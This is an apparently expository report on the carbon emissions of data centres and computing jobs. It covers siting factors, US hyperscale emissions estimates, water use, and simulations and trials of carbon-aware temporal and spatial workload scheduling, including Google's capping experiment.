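*The Carbon Footprint of Bioinformatics* (Grealey, Lannelongue and colleagues, 2022) used the Green Algorithms calculator to estimate the footprint of a genome-wide association study, which searches for genetic variants linked to a trait. The job covered 100 traits in UK Biobank, a database of 500,000 people. Running it on Google's cloud in Britain would emit 81% less than running it in an average data centre in Australia, a saving of 705 kg.

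The calculation uses a PUE of 1.67 for an average data centre and 1.11 for Google's. The carbon intensities are 880 g/kWh for Australia, 453 for the United States and 253 for Britain. The job's computing energy works out at about 590 kWh, which gives these emissions for each combination of grid and building:

| Grid | Average data centre | Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 871 kg | 579 kg |
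| United States | 448 kg | 298 kg |
| Britain | 250 kg | 166 kg |

Moving to a more efficient data centre in Australia would cut emissions by 34%, while moving to an average one in Britain would cut them by 71%. The more efficient data centre would save 292 kg in Australia but only 84 kg in Britain, because the saving also depends on the grid. A university on a clean grid therefore saves little carbon by moving its work to a more efficient cloud data centre, while one on a coal-heavy grid saves more from the same move and much more from moving to a cleaner grid.

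The comparison makes the cloud look somewhat better than it is, because it sets the average building against one of the most efficient. Google's 1.11 is also an average for its whole fleet, and its British site may differ. The gap between buildings may also have narrowed. Data Center Post, a trade site, cites an industry report in which data-centre companies had an average PUE of 1.38 in 2025 and the largest operators about 1.21. Moving from a PUE of 1.38 to 1.21 would cut electricity use by only 12%. However, the 1.38 average covers commercial providers, and a server room in a university department could be much less efficient.

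Grealey and colleagues also assume that the processors are identical and fully busy in every location. Moving a job would save more than the table shows if the local cluster has older chips. It would save less if the local cluster is already running and half empty, because much of its idle consumption would continue after the job moved.

For this job, updating the software would have cut the footprint as much as changing the grid. Version 2.3 of the analysis program has a footprint 73% smaller than version 1. Updating also doesn't require moving any data, which matters for genetic records because researchers often cannot send them to another country.

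### Where large American data centres stand

The clean grids in these comparisons help only if data centres run on them. Researchers at Harvard University and elsewhere surveyed 403 US hyperscale data centres, the largest class, and published the results in *Nature Sustainability*. Dominici (2026), one of the researchers, describes the study in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*. The researchers estimate that the sites used 68 to 99 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, around 1.8% of American electricity, and caused 21 to 31 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The central estimate is 25.7 million tonnes, roughly what Denmark emits in a year.

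No public list of these data centres exists, so the researchers made one. According to National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire State* (2026), they started from a commercial database and checked every site against satellite images. They then estimated each site's electricity use from its power capacity and assumptions about how much of that capacity it uses. For example, a 40 MW site that runs at two-thirds of capacity all year uses about 234 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

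The method estimates emissions by matching each data centre to its balancing authority, the organisation that keeps electricity supply equal to demand in its region. It then assigns the data centre's electricity use to all the power stations in that region, in proportion to how much each generates. If a coal plant produces 5% of the region's electricity, it is counted as supplying 5% of the data centre's electricity. Adding up the emissions from every plant's share gives the same result as multiplying the data centre's electricity use by the region's average carbon intensity.

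This produces a location-based footprint, which may miss gas generators on a data centre's own site. Because the method uses average rather than marginal intensities, it does not estimate how emissions would change if a data centre closed or moved.

About 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels, including 38% from natural gas and 15% from coal. Dominici reports that about a quarter of the demand was in regions with dirtier electricity than the national average, and that electricity in Wyoming was more than twice as carbon-intensive as electricity in Oregon.

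People still quote earlier versions of this work, whose estimates differ greatly from the published ones. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,132 data centres of all sizes and put their carbon intensity 48% above the national average. A later working paper, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, also by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, covered the same 403 sites as the published study. It estimated emissions of more than 52 million tonnes and a carbon intensity 52% above the national average of 369 g/kWh.

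The published study's estimate of emissions is half the working paper's, mostly because it implies a lower carbon intensity. The working paper's estimate of electricity use, 93.66 TWh, lies within the published study's range. Dividing emissions by electricity gives about 555 g/kWh in the working paper and about 310 g/kWh in the published study. The sites' estimated carbon intensity therefore fell from well above the national average to somewhat below it.

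The lower figure is much more plausible. In the working paper, just under 60% of the electricity came from fossil fuels, so an overall intensity of 555 g/kWh would require fossil plants to emit an average of more than 900 g/kWh. American coal plants emit roughly 1,000 g/kWh at the chimney, but most of the fossil power came from gas plants, which emit roughly 400. (CodeCarbon's table has a much higher value for gas, 743 g/kWh.) With gas at 400 g/kWh and coal at 1,000, the published shares give an overall intensity of about 300 g/kWh, close to the new result.

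This study therefore no longer supports the claim that American data centres cluster on unusually dirty grids. They are still concentrated in a few states, however. Virginia's 142 sites, out of 403, use about 21 TWh, a quarter of the total. Data centres in Oregon use 11 TWh, those in Ohio 9 and those in Iowa 7, and the four states together account for more than half of the electricity.

At 310 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.2, the 64-GPU training run would emit about 5.7 tonnes in an average American hyperscale data centre, around 40% more than the 4.0 tonnes in an average European one. The comparison is rough because the Harvard study counts only carbon dioxide, while Öko-Institut includes other greenhouse gases. Emissions also vary widely around both averages, and moving a job from Wyoming to Oregon would save more than moving it from the average American site to the average European one.

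Emissions from these sites have grown more slowly than their electricity use. The previous peer-reviewed estimate, for 2018, was 10.5 million tonnes from 23 TWh, or about 457 g/kWh. By 2024–25, electricity use had at least tripled, but emissions had risen only about two and a half times. Some of the difference may come from changes in how the estimates were made, but American grids also became cleaner over this period.

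Where companies build new data centres will soon matter more than where existing ones are. *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers*, by the research group emLab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, cites a projection that companies will build 65 data centres a month in the United States from 2026 to 2030, up from 7 a month from 2010 to 2025. If that happens, about three-quarters of the US data centres built from 2010 to 2030 will have been built after 2025.

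### What draws operators to a site

An operator choosing a site considers the price of electricity, how soon the grid can supply it, the distance to users, taxes and regulation. Carbon intensity may affect the choice through the company's climate targets or through a carbon price, which charges power stations for their emissions and so makes fossil-fuel electricity more expensive.

*Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, examines the effect of carbon prices. Carbon leakage occurs when a business moves to a place with weaker climate policy to avoid paying them. An AI company could send jobs over the internet to a data centre with cheaper, dirtier power, or build its next data centre there. Much AI computing is flexible enough to move, and most of the world's capacity is in the United States and China,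 which have weaker climate policies than the European Union.

Schmid and colleagues nevertheless expect only moderate leakage. The AI industry is growing fast and can pass higher costs on to its customers. Data-protection rules and companies' climate targets also discourage moves. This conclusion rests mainly on economic theory, since there is little direct evidence of why operators chose particular sites.

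A rough calculation suggests why a carbon price has little effect on an individual customer. On the 700 g/kWh grid, the 64-GPU job emits 12.9 tonnes from electricity. If each GPU rents for €2 an hour, the job costs about €30,700, and a carbon price of €70 a tonne, passed on in full, would add about €900, or 3%. Moving the job to the 16 g/kWh grid would save nearly all of that €900, but a slightly cheaper rental offer elsewhere could easily outweigh the saving.

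Electricity prices matter more to the company that builds a data centre than to someone running a single job. A difference of five cents per kilowatt-hour changes the cost of the 64-GPU job by about €920, and that of running a data centre that draws 100 MW all year by €44 million. Cheap power can come from hydropower in one country and coal in another, so choosing a site for its low prices can either cut or raise emissions.

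Cheap electricity is of little use to a site that cannot get a grid connection. Le Goff, Inderwildi and colleagues (2025), in *From Gridlock to Grid Asset*, a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, warn that connection queues and slow permits could hold back construction. They find that data centres routinely reserve 30–40% more grid capacity than they use, which makes the shortage worse. A company whose accelerators will be outdated in a few years has a strong reason to choose the site that can open soonest. Some operators avoid the wait by building their own gas-fired power plants.

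In Europe, these pressures sometimes favour cleaner grids. Le Goff and colleagues report that differences in price, grid capacity and planning rules have sometimes shifted construction towards the Nordic countries and other outlying areas. They recommend that governments designate "ready-to-connect" zones in places with low-carbon generation and spare grid capacity. The centre's members include companies with an interest in faster construction. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the energy company E.ON were among the report's supporters.

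Distance matters less for AI than for many other services. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a data centre 1,500 km away adds roughly 15 milliseconds to a round trip. A chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer will not notice this delay, and it is irrelevant for training. The chips within one training run need fast links to each other, so there is reason to keep them together, but the data centre that houses them does not need to be near a city.

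Taxes and permits can override all of these considerations. Virginia, for example, exempts qualifying data-centre equipment from sales tax, which can save more on a building full of accelerators than modestly cheaper electricity would. emLab says that local permits and electricity purchase agreements determine where data centres are located in the United States.

According to Schmid and colleagues, leakage could get worse if renewable energy grows slowly, because the differences between grids would persist. It could also get worse if too many data centres are built where electricity is emission-intensive, because their spare capacity could take in work from elsewhere. If demand for AI fell short of forecasts, operators of half-empty data centres on coal-heavy grids would have a reason to offer low prices.

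### Water and competition for clean power

A low-carbon site can still be a poor choice if water is scarce. Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, which uses less electricity than chillers that don't evaporate it. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI servers in the United States could have an annual water footprint of 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres and add 24 to 44 million tonnes of emissions. *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom* (Marshall, 2025) reports that the team's road map for lower emissions favours states with considerable renewable resources.

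The two aims can conflict, as they did in Uruguay. Its grid runs mostly on hydropower, wind and biomass, which makes it attractive for low-carbon computing. Google's plan for a data centre there drew protests in 2023, during a drought so severe that the capital's tap water turned salty. Google later changed the design to use air cooling.

Saving water in this way adds little to emissions on a clean grid. If cooling without evaporation raised a building's PUE from 1.1 to 1.3, the 64-GPU job would use about 3,070 kWh more electricity. This would add 49 kg of emissions at 16 g/kWh, but 2,150 kg at 700 g/kWh. A site with clean power and little water may still be a good choice if the operator accepts higher electricity bills and the grid can supply the extra power.

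Residents may also object that a data centre uses clean electricity that others need. Schmid and colleagues warn that data centres could slow the shift away from fossil fuels in transport and industry by competing for renewable power. If a data centre takes hydropower that a steelworks would have used to replace coal, the data centre's footprint looks small while emissions elsewhere stay high. The grid's average carbon intensity would not show this.

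These problems vary from town to town. Duke University's Nicholas Institute (2025) suggests that policymakers could require energy and water use estimates from developers before approving construction. It also argues that siting decisions should give more weight to the availability of renewable energy and water. An early estimate would help residents judge a proposal and, if made public, would later help customers.

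### What a customer can find out

A customer who rents computing usually chooses a cloud region, which may contain several buildings, and cannot choose where those buildings are. To compare regions, the customer needs the carbon intensity of each region's grid and the PUE of its buildings.

Google's documentation lists the grid's average carbon intensity and a carbon-free energy percentage for each of its cloud regions. The percentage measures how much of the electricity used each hour is matched by carbon-free supply on the same grid, including power Google has contracted for. Amazon and Microsoft publish PUE figures for many of their regions.

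Providers also offer dashboards that estimate a customer's emissions after a job has run. Dashboards are less useful for choosing a region if they report only market-based figures, which can be near zero on any grid.

Under EU rules adopted in 2024, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing power must report their energy use, water use, PUE and share of renewable energy to a European database. The database publishes only totals and averages, so customers can use it to compare the efficiency of data centres in different countries but not to choose between two sites. Le Goff and colleagues recommend that the EU consider how best to require data centres to report their emissions as well. They also regard PUE as outdated because it doesn't measure how efficiently the computers themselves work.

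Dominici notes that operators in the United States rarely publish where their largest data centres are or how much power they draw, and that rules seldom require them to. Her team has released its code, and Guidi and colleagues also describe a public website with their estimates of electricity use and emissions by state and balancing authority. A customer who knows roughly where a cloud region is can use regional data like these, but can't use them to compare the efficiency of individual data centres in the same area.

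## Moving work in time and place: simulations

Regional averages are enough for choosing a location once, but each grid's carbon intensity changes from hour to hour. Carbon-aware scheduling uses these differences to decide when or where a job runs. Temporal shifting delays or pauses work until the grid's electricity is cleaner, and spatial shifting sends it to a data centre on a cleaner grid. Much of the research uses simulations, which can test thousands of schedules without delaying real jobs. *Carbon-Aware Spatio-Temporal Workload Shifting in Edge–Cloud Environments* (Asadov, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies. Eleven considered both kinds of shifting, and only two developed an algorithm that optimised them together.

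A simulation needs a record of past carbon intensity, usually hour by hour, and a list of jobs with their submission times, lengths, power and deadlines. The jobs may come from a real data centre's logs, or the researchers may invent them. The program first runs every job where and when its user submitted it, multiplies each hour's energy use by that hour's carbon intensity and adds up the results. It then replays the same jobs under a scheduling rule and compares the two totals. Because the record is historical, the rule can also use the actual carbon intensities of later hours. It then saves more than it could in practice, where only forecasts would be available.

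### Two algorithms for temporal shifting

Suppose a job needs two hours of computing at 1 kW and must finish within six hours, which leaves four hours of slack. Hour by hour, the grid's carbon intensity is 400, 150, 380, 180, 350 and 300 g/kWh.

If the job can't be interrupted, the algorithm slides a two-hour window along the series, adds up the intensities inside it and picks the window with the lowest total. The five possible totals are 550, 530, 560, 530 and 650. If the job can pause, the algorithm picks the two cleanest hours.

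| Schedule | Hours used | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Run at once | 1 and 2 | 400 + 150 = 550 g |
| Best unbroken slot | 2 and 3 | 150 + 380 = 530 g |
| Best hours with a pause | 2 and 4 | 150 + 180 = 330 g |

Delay alone saves less than 4% here, while pausing saves 40%, because each clean hour has dirty hours on either side. Real grids usually change more smoothly, so the difference between the two algorithms is smaller for short jobs. The example also ignores the overhead of saving a paused job's state and loading it again later.

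Spatial shifting needs an even simpler algorithm, which picks the cleanest region the job is allowed to use. It can pick once, using annual averages, or pick again every hour.

### The most that shifting could save

Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting*, estimated upper limits on the savings from both methods. They used hourly average carbon intensities from 2020 to 2022 for 123 regions, including 99 known data-centre locations. Their simulated jobs lasted from under a minute to a week and started at every hour of the year. The scheduler had perfect foresight, and moving or pausing a job took no time or energy. The regions' average intensity was 368 g/kWh, and the savings below are also per kilowatt-hour.

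Sweden had the cleanest grid, at 16 g/kWh, so moving all the work there would save 352 g/kWh, or 96%. But Sweden could not host the world's computing, so Sukprasert and colleagues also modelled regions with equal capacity, half of it idle. The dirtiest region sends its work to the cleanest, the second dirtiest to the second cleanest, and so on. This reduces the saving to 190 g/kWh. The remaining emissions, 178 g/kWh, are the average for the cleaner half of the regions, which are now full while the other half are empty.

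Interactive services also have to respond quickly. If users accept up to 250 milliseconds of network delay, every region can send work to the cleanest one. This saves 92.5% with unlimited capacity and 45.7% with regions half full. Sukprasert and colleagues estimate the practical potential of spatial shifting at about 115 g after accounting for capacity, latency and privacy limits.

Moving a job every hour to the cleanest region in its part of the world saves very little more than moving it once (less than 10 g), even though the simulation assumes that moves have no overhead. The regions' ranking rarely changes, because a grid that runs on hydropower is cleaner than one that runs on coal at almost any hour. A customer choosing between regions can therefore get most of the benefit by using a table of annual averages.

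Shifting jobs in time saves less, and the saving depends heavily on the job's length. With 24 hours of slack, delay saves an average of 57 g for a one-hour job but only 3 g for a week-long job. The one-hour job can move to the cleanest hour of the next day, while delaying the week-long job only swaps some hours at the beginning for similar hours at the end.

Pausing helps day-long jobs most, saving a further 18 g. With a day of slack, such a job can use the cleanest 24 hours out of 48, which usually include two daily low points. A week-long job has to run for 168 of the 192 hours available, so delay and pausing together save only about 11 g, or 3% of the global average.

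Delaying the ten-day, 64-GPU training run from the worked example by up to a day would save about 55 kg, assuming the delay saves 3 g/kWh. Moving the run from the 193 g/kWh grid to the 16 g/kWh grid would save about 3,260 kg.

Savings grow slowly as slack increases. Averaged over all job lengths, temporal shifting saves 31 g with a day of slack and about four times as much, 127 g, with a year. Real workloads would save less than these averages suggest because long jobs use most of the electricity. In records from one of Google's clusters, 1% of jobs accounted for 90% of resource use.

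Many grids also vary too little for waiting to help. In more than 70% of the regions, the standard deviation of carbon intensity within a day was less than a tenth of the mean. Coal, gas, nuclear and hydropower can all produce steady output, so this group includes both very dirty and very clean grids. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025), which simulated delays to research computing in seven regions, found little or no benefit in South Africa.

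When a job can move in both time and place, the place usually matters more. In the Netherlands, South Korea and Utah, the carbon intensity of electricity varies enough from hour to hour that delaying work cuts emissions by a fair amount, but sending work there from elsewhere often cuts them little or increases them. Sweden and Ontario are good destinations, even though waiting for a cleaner hour there achieves almost nothing.

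Forecast errors reduce these savings only modestly. Sukprasert and colleagues found that errors of 50% raised the emissions of the shifted jobs by 10–12%. A published forecasting model had errors of up to about 14%, which would raise those emissions by around 3%. *A User-centric Kubernetes-based Architecture for Green Cloud Computing* (2025) also found only a small difference between forecasts and perfect foresight. Its largest savings came from differences between regions.

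As grids become cleaner, carbon-aware scheduling can save less. On a grid that averages 50 g/kWh, even a perfect schedule can't save more than 50 g per kWh on an average job. Sukprasert and colleagues found that savings fell when they simulated adding renewables, although they note in their conclusion that gains from temporal shifting could grow as carbon intensity becomes more variable.

As a grid gets cleaner, the carbon saved by delaying a job can rise and then fall. On a coal grid that stays at 800 g/kWh all day, delaying a job saves no carbon. If solar power cuts the midday figure to 400 g/kWh, moving an evening job to midday saves 400 g/kWh. If wind and storage later cut the evening figure to 60 g/kWh and the midday figure to 20 g/kWh, the same delay saves only 40 g/kWh.

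### The earlier case for waiting

Shifting work in time looked more promising in *Let's Wait Awhile* (Wiesner, Behnke and colleagues, 2021). The researchers examined how much carbon a data centre could save by using the same energy when electricity was cleaner, without moving work elsewhere. They calculated half-hourly carbon intensities for Germany, Great Britain, France and California in 2020 and simulated two kinds of work. Their main results allow for a 5% forecast error.

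One simulation covered a half-hour job that runs every night at 1 am, such as a software test. Letting the scheduler choose any time between 5 pm and 9 am cut emissions by 4.1% in France, 7.4% in Great Britain, 11.2% in Germany and 33.7% in California. The saving in California was so large because the wide window let jobs run after sunrise, when solar power is available. With a narrower window of 9 pm to 5 am, California's saving was almost negligible.

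The other simulation was based on a real machine-learning project at NVIDIA that ran 3,387 jobs and used 325 MWh. Wiesner and colleagues assumed that researchers submitted these jobs during working hours and that each took between four hours and four days. Under one rule, a job that would finish at night or over a weekend could finish any time before 9 am on the next working day. Under a looser rule, researchers looked at results only on Monday and Thursday mornings.

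| Deadline | Saving with unbroken runs | Saving with pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Next working day | 2.5–6.3% | 5.7–8.5% |
| Next Monday or Thursday | 6.1–14.4% | 13.3–18.9% |

The ranges cover the four regions. Weekends help because lower demand lets power companies burn less fossil fuel, and Germany's average carbon intensity was 26% lower at weekends than on working days. Pausing helped most in California, where a job lasting several days could use each day's solar power and stop at night. Pausing was also more sensitive to forecast errors, because the algorithm picks individual half-hours and a single wrong value can make it pick a bad one.

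Wiesner and colleagues describe shifting work towards nights and weekends as "a meaningful approach" to using cleaner energy. They emphasise that savings of around 5% are possible without disturbing anyone's working day. They also recommend that service contracts specify a time window instead of a fixed time, and that users tell the scheduler when they need their results.

Wiesner and colleagues' savings are close to those of Sukprasert and colleagues, who found that a day of slack saves 31 g, or 8.4% of the global average. The papers differ more in what they compare the saving with. Wiesner and colleagues compare it with running the job immediately, and consider a 5% cut worthwhile if it inconveniences nobody. Sukprasert and colleagues compare it with the much larger savings from moving work to other places, and with earlier hopes for carbon-aware scheduling. Small savings are worth pursuing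 only if delaying work has almost no drawbacks, which later simulations have called into question.

### Full machines and idle machines

Many earlier estimates calculate the saving for each job separately and then take an average, which assumes that a machine will be free whenever a job is due to run. *OpenDC-STEAM* (Niewenhuis, Talluri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three servers and five jobs. The scheduler delays all five jobs to the same clean period, but only three can start, and one of those stops when its server fails. A job-by-job calculation would count all five as successes, although only two finish in the clean period. It would also leave out the electricity that servers use while they wait for delayed work.

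Niewenhuis and colleagues built a simulator that includes queues, failures and idle power, and used it to replay records from a Dutch research cluster, an Italian supercomputer and a Google data centre. Moving work in time saved at most about 7%, less than earlier studies had found. The saving depended on the workload, hardware and location, and on problems such as failed tasks.

Idle power also limits the savings from spatial shifting. Vanderbauwhede (2025), in *Modelling Scenarios for Carbon-aware Geographic Load Shifting of Compute Workloads*, assumes that an idle server uses 30% as much power as a busy one. If an hour of work moves from a 1 kW server on a 369 g/kWh grid to an identical idle server on a 36 g/kWh grid, the first server still emits 111 g while idle, so its emissions fall by 258 g. The second server's emissions rise by 25 g, from 11 g to 36 g. The net saving is 233 g, compared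 with 333 g if idle servers used no power.

Vanderbauwhede's model also includes embodied emissions, which stay the same wherever the work runs, and limits how much work can move. He applied it to pairs of identical supercomputing centres, using locations in Taiwan, Sweden, the United States and Britain. He reports savings as a share of both centres' combined emissions.

| Route | How busy the centres are | Share of the first centre's work that moves | Saving |
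|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Sweden | Taiwan 100%, Sweden 50% | 50% | 30.5% |
| Taiwan to Sweden | Both 80% | 25% | 13.6% |
| Taiwan to Sweden | Both 80% | 25%, half of the time | 6.8% |
| United States to Britain | Both 80% | 25% | 6.5% |
| United States to Britain | Both 80% | 25%, half of the time | 3.3% |

Vanderbauwhede considers the last row the most realistic, but even the saving shown there may be too high. The emissions he enters for the British centre imply a carbon intensity of about 124 g/kWh, while he gives 211 g/kWh in the text. With the higher figure, the savings in the last two rows would be about 3.5% and 1.8%.

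Vanderbauwhede also modelled four large AI data centres that run at 83% of capacity and send work to whichever sites have sun or wind. The savings were 4.6% in the solar scenario and 5.3% in the wind scenario. These results use the lower of the paper's two values for embodied emissions per server, 2,066 and 5,730 kg a year. The higher value would reduce the savings to about 3.5% and 3.9%. If AI computing grows by 22% a year, a forecast he cites, three months of growth would cancel out a 5% saving.

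These percentages are low partly because most of the work stays where it is. Moving a single job from Taiwan to Sweden still avoids most of its operational emissions, provided that Sweden has a free machine. Simulations like these have to assume how much work real data centres could move.

### Shifting AI requests

*CATS* (Chen and Zong, 2026) simulates AI inference. Its Carbon-Aware Task Simulator uses measurements of the time and energy that text, speech, image and video models need on four types of NVIDIA GPU. Chen and Zong replayed one day with 600,000 requests in four American regions, each with 65 GPUs. The GPUs were busy 37% of the time on average, which left plenty of room to move work.

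The comparison is with a scheduler that keeps every request in its own region and uses whichever GPU will finish it soonest.

| Scheduling rule | Emissions saved | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest local GPU | – | 0.6 seconds |
| Lowest-carbon local GPU | 14.7% | 45 seconds |
| Lowest-carbon local GPU, with delays | 16.1% | 58 seconds |
| Lowest-carbon GPU in any region | 38.4% | 126 seconds |

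Nearly all of the 16.1% came from choosing more efficient GPUs. Delaying requests cut the remaining emissions by only 1.7%. Most requests had to finish within seconds or minutes, and only video generation could wait up to three hours, so the scheduler delayed just 0.4% of all requests. Even these few delays caused problems, because delayed requests could overtake others in the queue. Overall, 3.3% of requests missed their deadlines, and almost all of these were ones the scheduler had not chosen to delay.

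Moving requests between regions saved much more than delaying them, even when every region had the same GPUs. With identical A100s everywhere, Chen and Zong found that spatial shifting saved 27.5% and temporal shifting about 2%. However, an average wait of over two minutes would be unacceptable for a chatbot. The simulation allowed text requests between two and three and a half minutes, so its results are a better guide to background work than to live conversation. It also covers a single day and uses marginal carbon intensities, which can rank regions differently from the average intensities used in the other simulations.

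### What users pay in delay and money

In *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*, Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues measured both the savings and the drawbacks of shifting work. For interactive requests, the drawback is network delay. Sending requests from ten European regions to the cleanest data centre in Europe cut emissions by 63% and added an average of 17 milliseconds to the round trip. Shifting requests within the United States cut emissions by 43% and added 32 milliseconds. Sending the requests to Quebec or Ontario avoided nearly all their emissions but took longer, especially from Europe.

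They also tested part of this on Google's cloud, with a client in Nevada and servers in ten North American regions. The program replayed past carbon intensities, and the client sent small calculations to the cleanest region within its latency limit. Allowing 10 milliseconds of extra delay cut emissions by 45%, mostly by sending work to Los Angeles, and allowing 70 milliseconds cut them by 94%. These results closely matched the simulation's predictions.

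Batch jobs finish later when they are scheduled to cut emissions, and the delay rises steeply as users seek larger cuts. On California's grid, cutting emissions by 25% took 15 extra hours for a one-hour job and 85 extra hours for a 48-hour job. For a 12-hour job, going from a 25% cut to 30% doubled the extra wait, and reaching 35% quadrupled it.

Users can cut emissions without delaying a job by running it on more servers when electricity is clean and pausing it when electricity is dirty. This costs more because doubling the servers rarely doubles the speed, so the job uses more server time in total. Hanafy and colleagues simulated 24-hour jobs that could use up to eight servers and still had to finish on time. Emissions from training ResNet18, an image-recognition model that runs efficiently on many servers, fell by up to 55%, while the cost rose by at most 11%. For a physics simulation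 that gained less speed from extra servers, emissions fell by up to 33% and the cost rose by up to 36%.

A scheduler can avoid the worst of these trade-offs by weighing the carbon saved against the delay. In a test with a 24-hour job that could wait up to 100 hours, Hanafy and colleagues' version halved the delay and gave up about 4% of the carbon saving.

### Crowding into the same clean hours

If many customers follow the same carbon-intensity data, they will choose the same hours and regions. Hanafy and colleagues call the resulting surge a stampede. They simulated ten data centres in North America whose customers all sent interactive requests to the cleanest region within reach. Peak demand at the cleanest sites tripled when customers accepted 20 milliseconds of extra delay and rose tenfold when they accepted 70.

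Batch jobs crowd together in the same way. Hanafy and colleagues ran simulations using records of 158,000 AI training jobs from the Chinese company Alibaba and California's carbon intensities. When every job could wait for up to 24 hours, emissions fell by 25.4%, but peak demand rose to 3.5 times its original level. The data centre's electricity bill doubled, because large customers often pay a monthly charge based on their highest power draw. On Quebec's steady grid, letting jobs both wait and use extra servers cut emissions by only 2%, but peak demand rose to 3.6 times the original.

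These simulations put no limit on the number of machines. A real operator would have to buy more hardware or let jobs queue, and buying hardware could cancel out the carbon saving. For example, a cluster might have 100 GPUs, half of them busy on average, with each busy GPU drawing 1 kW on a 280 g/kWh grid at a PUE of 1.2. The busy GPUs would emit about 16.8 kg an hour, so a 25.4% saving would be 4.3 kg an hour. Meeting a peak 3.5 times as high would take 250 more GPUs. At the 23 g per GPU-hour calculated earlier for the Kuma cluster, manufacturing them would add about 5.8 kg an hour, not counting their electricity.

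Clusters are more likely to let jobs queue, but this reduces the saving. When Hanafy and colleagues added a limit on capacity, busier clusters saved less. On a very busy cluster, using extra servers during clean hours could increase total emissions, because jobs ran less efficiently and took up machines that other jobs needed.

Simple limits can prevent much of the crowding. Jobs under an hour are numerous but cause few of the emissions. Shifting only longer jobs in time cut the new peak by 40% and kept 85% of the carbon saving. Moving interactive requests only when the other grid was at least 100 g/kWh cleaner reduced the peak in Ontario and kept 90% of the saving. For shared research clusters, *COAST* (2026) similarly recommends start times based on both carbon intensity and how many other jobs will be running.

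A cloud provider can apply limits like these across its whole service, but an individual customer can't see what other customers are planning. Hanafy and colleagues suggest that the provider could also spread demand by offering discounts for quieter hours.

### Getting a new site ready

Most of these simulations let a job start at its new location immediately, but in practice its software and data have to be there first. Copying 10 terabytes of training data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. Estimates of the emissions from moving work vary widely. Vanderbauwhede cites overheads from 0.5% to 100%, but uses no more than 1% because network equipment draws almost the same power however much data it carries.

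A request to a language model contains very little data, but the site that receives it must already have the model loaded in its GPUs' memory. Du, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial LLM Workload Shifting Needs Foresight*, simulated three data centres serving three openly available models. Every 15 minutes, their scheduler decided which models to load at each site and where to send requests. It had to keep up with demand while each site's electricity price and power limit changed.

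The scheduler met all the demand when its plan included loading times. When it planned as if models loaded instantly, it served only 67.4% of the requested output, because requests went to sites that weren't ready. A scheduler that looked only 30 minutes ahead served 95.4%. In one case, demand peaked at around 11 pm, and the plan that included loading times began loading extra copies of the model at about 9:30 pm.

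Du and colleagues minimised cost rather than emissions, but a carbon-aware scheduler would face the same delay. It would need to predict demand and carbon intensity far enough ahead to load the model before the clean period began. Keeping copies loaded at several sites avoids the wait, but each copy occupies GPUs and uses power even when no requests arrive. Du and colleagues' scheduler often left models loaded when demand fell, because unloading and reloading them would have cost more. For a service with steady demand, staying in one clean region avoids most of this overhead.

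## Scheduling in working data centres: trials and capacity estimates

Google has tested carbon-aware scheduling on its own clusters, and the start-up Emerald AI has run trials on smaller groups of GPUs. Google's main aim was to use cleaner electricity, while Emerald mostly tested whether a data centre could use less power when the grid was under strain.

### Google's carbon-aware system

Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters*, described how Google delayed flexible work across its data centres. Work counted as flexible if it could wait up to 24 hours, as video processing, data compaction and some machine learning could. The system left alone services such as Search and Maps, and also the work of Google's cloud customers. It repeated the same steps every day:

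1. It collected forecasts of the next day's average carbon intensity, hour by hour, for each data centre's grid. The mean error ranged from 0.4% to 26%, depending on the grid and how far ahead the forecast looked.
2. It predicted how much computing each cluster would need. For inflexible work it made an hourly forecast, and for flexible work it forecast only the daily total, which is easier to predict than the hourly pattern.
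3. It set an hourly cap on each cluster's computing, choosing the caps that minimised a weighted sum of carbon emissions and peak power. Over the whole day, the caps had to leave enough room for all the expected work plus a safety margin.
4. The next day, each cluster's job scheduler treated the cap as the size of the cluster. Inflexible work had priority, so when the cap was low, flexible jobs waited in a queue.

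Google aimed for flexible work to run short of capacity no more than about one day a month. If a cluster came close to its daily limit two days in a row, the system stopped capping it for a week.

The safety margin limited how much work the system could move. In one cluster, the caps averaged 18% above the load, and power fell by about 8% for the six hours with the highest carbon intensity. In another, where the load was harder to predict, the margin was 33% and power fell by a similar amount for only three hours. A third cluster had so little flexible work that its power use barely changed. On a typical day, about a tenth of clusters could not be capped because they were too full or lacked the necessary data.

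These examples come from a single day, but Google also ran a randomised experiment. For two months from 12 February 2021, each cluster had a 50% chance each day of following the caps. Radovanović and colleagues compared the same clusters' power on capped and uncapped days. Across the clusters on one campus, the caps lowered average power by 1–2% in the hours with the highest carbon intensity. Because capped days were chosen at random, differences in weather or workload are unlikely to explain the result.

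A 1–2% drop in power at certain hours cuts the day's emissions by a much smaller percentage. Suppose a grid averages 400 g/kWh over a day, with 500 g/kWh in the six dirtiest hours and 300 g/kWh in the hours that take on the delayed work. Cutting a steady load by 2% for those six hours moves 0.5% of the day's electricity and reduces the day's emissions by 0.25%. Radovanović and colleagues did not publish a carbon saving, and they warned that simply multiplying the change in power by carbon intensity might give the wrong answer.

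When Google tried deeper and longer caps, total flexible computing in the capped clusters fell slightly, possibly because some jobs could not wait and others moved to different clusters. Those moves could have raised or lowered emissions, depending on the grids involved.

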